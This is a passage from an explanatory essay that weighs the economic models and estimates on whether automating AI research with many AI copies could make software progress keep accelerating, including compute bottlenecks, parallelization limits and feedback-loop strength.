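Agents can build on one another's results too, at least when a score shows whether a method helps. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), groups of agents looked for better ways to prompt a model to solve math problems. Agents that could read their own earlier papers raised the score by 11.4% over the starting point, and several groups that shared papers raised it by 13.7%. No person had to understand the papers before the next agent used them. A company could use agents the same way to improve its own software, where tests show whether a change helps. Papers whose value is harder to measure would still have to compete for readers.

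### When a field publishes more than people can read

Scientists were publishing more papers than anyone could read long before AI agents wrote any. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations and found that when a field publishes more papers in a year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already highly cited. The list of most-cited papers changes less from year to year, and a new paper is less likely to ever join it. New papers also become less likely to displace earlier work.

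Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on well-known work, and that with so many new ideas competing, few get enough attention to develop. If they are right, thousands of extra papers could slow the adoption of the best new ideas even if every paper is correct. But their evidence is a correlation. Large fields also tend to be older, and leading ideas may change slowly in an old field because its main questions are already settled. Citations are also an imperfect guide to what authors learned, since they record only the papers that authors chose to mention.

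Copies might avoid part of this problem, since a laboratory could have one read every new paper. But a copy could read everything and still not be open to others' ideas. The agents on alphaXiv had plenty of capacity to read one another's work, yet tended to cite papers from their own laboratories.

Large numbers of agents could also make people share less. In a comment that Willison reproduced the day after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians might then keep promising directions to themselves. If Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had kept their method to themselves, neither OpenAI's agents nor Buckmaster and Alpöge could have built on it.

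## Could copied researchers make AI progress keep accelerating?

Copied AI researchers could speed up their later work by improving the software they run on, whereas discovering a drug doesn't make copies better at finding the next one. If the AI researchers find a way to run a model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies to look for the next improvement. Better software can also make each copy more capable. Writers on AI call this loop a software intelligence explosion if it makes progress faster and faster without additional chips.

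AI progress keeps accelerating only if better software adds research capacity faster than further improvements become harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

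| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling of the software requires three times as many papers as the one before, the workforce can't keep up and progress slows down. If it requires only 50% more, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. At that rate, the software would double infinitely many times within eight months, though real software would hit some physical limit first.

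### The condition for acceleration

The idea production function, growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β), gives a more general condition if A stands for the efficiency of AI software. As before, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Once copies do all the research, better software means more researchers, so L = k × A, where k depends on the number of chips. Substituting this for L gives

growth rate of A = θ × k^λ × A^(λ − β)

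The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers often write the condition for a rising growth rate as r > 1, where r = λ/β. In Eth and Davidson's example, λ is 1, and progress slows down when β is about 1.6 and accelerates when β is about 0.6.

The number of copies at the start affects k, which is not part of this condition. If λ is 0.4, a hundred times as many copies would make progress 6.3 times as fast, but they would not stop it from slowing down if it was already doing so. Software could still improve a lot before progress became slow. Eth and Davidson calculate that if software doubles in the first month and r is 0.7, it improves about 30-fold within a year. They also warn that the first AI systems able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies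 would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

Past growth rates are enough to estimate r, though not λ and β separately. When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. Tadepalli collected several such estimates, including two from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in areas of AI with the number of people publishing in them.

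| Estimate | Software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Most of these estimates also measure the computing needed to train a model, but the number of copies depends on the computing needed to run one.

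### How quickly would it speed up?

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate. The central estimates, averaged over three areas of AI research, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the previous one (2^(β − λ)). If efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

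A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times (2^1.40) as fast. Naam singles out this assumption, which implies that a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. That is hard to believe, whether the researchers are people or copies. Chan and colleagues list duplicated work as an obstacle and warn that the formula may fail for very large workforces.

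Chan and colleagues' timing depends heavily on λ, even if r stays the same. With a λ of 0.4, the same r requires a β of about 0.29. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the one before, and reaching ten times today's pace takes 30 doublings over about four and a half years. That is a billion-fold improvement in software, compared with a few hundred-fold in the original calculation, and the software might reach its limits long before then. On the other hand, both calculations start from today's pace and leave out any jump in speed when millions of copies first join the research.

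### When experiments need chips

More copies would not bring more chips for experiments. To include this limit, economists often use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of progress, K is the computing power for experiments and L is the amount of thinking, all set to 1 today. The weight α is usually set to a half, and ρ measures how well thinking can replace experiments. If ρ is 1, the two are interchangeable. If ρ is below zero, research needs both, and a shortage of either limits progress.

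Suppose the chips (K) stay the same while the amount of thinking (L) grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so with K at 1 the speed-up approaches α^(1/ρ). For α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5) = 32, so even an infinite number of researchers could not speed up progress more than 32-fold. The table gives the speed-up for other values.

| ρ | 100 times as much thinking | 1,000 times | A million times | Limit |
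|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A limit on speed also prevents lasting acceleration. Once extra thinking stops helping, ideas still get harder to find, so progress slows down again.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. An estimate for American manufacturing implies about −0.4, which would limit AI progress to six times its present speed. Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

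One of his reasons is that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied by about a factor of two. He calls applying them to a million-fold increase "heroic". The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. And they tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies find ways of working that suit the workers and equipment they have. A factory might take decades to reorganise, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

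He also argues that researchers need computing power only to run experiments, and that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could answer, like Greenblatt and Lifland's critic, that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. Davidson replies that progress in algorithms didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

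His remaining argument is that the limits in the table are implausibly low. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers would probably speed up progress at least tenfold, because they could make far better use of experiments and improve every part of the software. This is mostly a judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and not all researchers share it. The five people Forethought interviewed in 2024 expected 900 times as much thinking to speed up progress 2 to 20 times. In the formula, those speedups correspond to a ρ from −1 to −0.07.

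The exact value, between −0.2 and 0, makes little difference at first. With a hundred times as much thinking, the speed-up is 6-fold at −0.2 and 10-fold at 0. With a million times as much, it is 24-fold and 1,000-fold. Davidson therefore expects a shortage of chips to matter mainly in the later stages. He tentatively put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. To count, the gain had to be equivalent to 100,000 times as much training computation and come in under a year, without new hardware.

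### One set of data, two opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the same quantity at AI companies. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. A σ above 1 means computing power and researchers can largely replace each other, and a σ below 1 means research needs both.

Their method relies on prices. When chips get cheaper compared with researchers, a company will buy many more chips per researcher if it can replace one with the other, but will hardly change the mix if it needs them in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

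With computing power itself as the input, the estimated σ was 2.58, because computing had become much cheaper and the companies had bought much more of it per employee. With the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

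The answers differ because computing became cheaper per unit while large experiments became more expensive. The largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near their size rose even relative to wages. Meanwhile, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. This looks like a switch to a cheaper input if research depends on the amount of computing, but like paying more for a necessity if it depends on large experiments.

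We can't tell from the data which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The one-third figure is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, although the two sources may define these categories differently.

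If σ is above 1, the condition is still that λ must exceed β. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that each discovery would make the next one easier. They consider this fairly implausible.

### More researchers than anyone can use

Even with plenty of chips, a laboratory might not be able to divide the research among all its copies. The idea production function ignores this, since for any λ above zero a large enough workforce can make progress as fast as one likes. Trammell therefore makes parallelization technology a second requirement. Besides methods for coordinating agents, it includes tools such as a simulator accurate enough to replace tests that would otherwise have to wait for one another. Useful research effort is then whichever is smaller:

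useful effort = min(raw effort, effort that current methods can use)

If a laboratory has a million copied researchers but its methods can use only ten thousand, the other 990,000 add nothing until the methods improve, which itself takes research.

Trammell distinguishes three cases, depending on how quickly the methods improve once AI does the research:

- They improve at least as fast as raw effort grows. The limit never matters, and the usual condition for an explosion applies.
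- They improve more slowly than raw effort but faster than technology as a whole. Progress still explodes, but it takes longer.
- They improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but it doesn't keep rising.

Suppose that each time software efficiency doubles, raw effort doubles too, but the effort that a laboratory can use grows only by a factor of 2^π. The exponent λ − β in the growth formula then becomes λπ − β. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, progress accelerates if π is above 0.72 and slows down if it is below. At a π of 0.8, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, compared with 76% without the limit.

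If r is below 1, there is no explosion with or without Trammell's limit. If r is above 1, whether there is one also depends on π, which nobody has measured. Trammell thinks that coordination methods have usually kept up with the number of researchers, so history is little guide to what happens when that number suddenly increases enormously. He also expects that switching from people to copies, which can share their work more easily, would raise the limit once, by a lot, without removing it.

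Training runs are a clear example of work that has to wait. Chan and colleagues note that they can take three months or more. In their calculation, the ninth doubling of software efficiency takes only about two weeks, so a laboratory could not train a new model in that time unless training got shorter. After eight doublings, a laboratory could train a model as good as the original in about eight hours instead of three months, but this would use the whole efficiency gain for speed and leave none for improving the model. Developers can also improve an existing model with extra training and better tools, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

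### Why automating more of the work is not enough

Tadepalli shows that if AI takes over more and more kinds of research task but the number of copies stays the same, progress would eventually slow down. The same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets fewer of them. Automation can raise output for a while by freeing people for the tasks that remain. But output can never exceed what all the people and copies could do together, and that limit is fixed while ideas keep getting harder to find.

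In the economic models that Tadepalli builds on, growth lasts only if the number of researchers keeps rising. This requires population growth for human researchers and, for AI copies on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient software that lets each chip do more research. Tadepalli also counts doing the same task better at the same cost as efficiency, and uses "capability" only for the share of tasks that AI can do at all.

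Efficiency is not enough by itself either. If some tasks still need people, those tasks end up holding back everything else, however many copies do the rest. In Tadepalli's formula, the most research that a given staff can support is

staff × (1 / share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ now measures how well one research task can replace another. If tasks can't replace each other at all, σ is zero and the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law, which is tenfold with 90% of tasks automated. At Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold, because laboratories can do more of what AI does well and less of the rest.

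An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. The resulting ratio for automation, which works like r and has to exceed 1, is 3.45. The ratio for efficiency is only 1.07. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, and the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80%.

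As Tadepalli points out, the 49% reflects the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs, so it is not a forecast. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and including them could only lower the figure. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear answers, so the 60% may not apply to choosing research questions. The more useful result is that uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all the other inputs together. AI companies could reduce that uncertainty by publishing data they already have.

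### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves AI research enough to keep progress accelerating. They multiply three numbers: how much software progress a given increase in research effort brings, how much more capable that progress makes AI, and how much research effort the added capability contributes. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

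They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Using the available estimates, they find that the product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

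To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. The best Claude model had gained 16 points since early 2025, when such tools had no clear benefit. Spread evenly over those 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point. Naam calculated that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to keep progress accelerating.

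But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If all the benefit had come from the last eight points, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for running coding agents rose 100-fold in six months.

The threshold is uncertain as well. The 15% figure is based on software efficiency tripling every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth. If that estimate is right and research effort grows at the same rate as before, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. The available data suggest that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but they aren't conclusive.

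Cunningham and colleagues also think progress could come in spurts. If AI is good at improving only some of the processes in a training run, the others limit how far the run's cost can fall, as in Amdahl's law. AI research might speed up sharply while agents improve the processes they are good at, then slow down once the other processes make up most of the work. The gains might also be limited to skills that a program can test, which cover much of AI research but perhaps not most work in the economy.

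### Do extra agents add enough?

Naam disputes how much adding researchers helps. Eth and Davidson's example assumes that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and Chan and colleagues' calculation assumes an even larger effect. In the experiments Naam reviewed, performance on hard problems rose at best logarithmically with the number of agents, meaning that each tenfold increase added about the same amount. In some, it levelled off. He concludes that today's models could not sustain an explosion even with a billion copies.

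If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, the loop would eventually slow down for any β above zero, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power. In Eth and Davidson's explosive case, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. With logarithmic returns, going from 1,000 copies to 2,000 would make research only 10% faster, so the next doubling of efficiency would take about 36% longer.

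But benchmark scores can rise logarithmically with the number of agents even when the feedback loop is explosive, because a score doesn't measure the rate of discovery. Suppose that teams of different sizes work on the same software for the same time, and that a benchmark gives five points for each doubling of its efficiency. According to the idea production function, once the improvement is large compared with the starting point, the final efficiency is proportional to the number of agents raised to the power r. In Eth and Davidson's explosive case, r is 1.7, so ten times as many agents would make the software about 50 times as efficient, which would add about 28 points. Each further tenfold increase in agents would add about 28 more.

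Such experiments also mix two effects that the formula separates. A larger team gets further, so it meets harder problems, which lower its score. Estimating λ from that score and then subtracting β for ideas getting harder to find counts the difficulty twice. This affects the exponent of 0.08 from *Agensh*, where the agents probably passed the easiest tests first. But it doesn't explain every result that levels off. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one team of 100 agents did worse than one of 64, which suggests the agents were getting in one another's way.

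Whether the loop accelerates depends on how the copies' λ compares with that of the human researchers whose history supplied the estimates of r. Chan and colleagues' averages imply that β is about 72% of λ. If ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before, the loop accelerates only if the copies' λ is at least 72% of the human value. For a human λ of 1.40, copies would need 1.01, and for a human λ of 0.4, they would need 0.29. The exponent of 0.44 from Xiao and colleagues' robots would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one, and an exponent of 0.1 would meet neither. Predicting whether the loop accelerates therefore requires a better estimate of λ for people as well as a measurement for agents.

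Present agents also coordinate poorly. In Trammell's terms, the experiments measure how well the methods of 2026 use additional agents, so a better forum or a better-trained lead agent could change the result even if the problems stayed the same. Naam accepts that the returns may change and wishes there were more data. His curves for a billion agents also extrapolate far beyond the largest group tested, just as Davidson says the economic estimates of ρ are extrapolated far beyond their data. But the explosive models rely on an untested extrapolation too, because nobody has shown that large groups of agents get the returns those models assume.

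Noah Smith, the economics writer who republished Naam's essay on his blog, was not sure how much the argument matters while the models keep improving steadily. The experiments changed only the number of copies, but in the loop the copies would also improve. For Tadepalli's condition, a copy that does twice as much useful work with the same computing power counts as much as a second copy, and it avoids the need for coordination between two copies.
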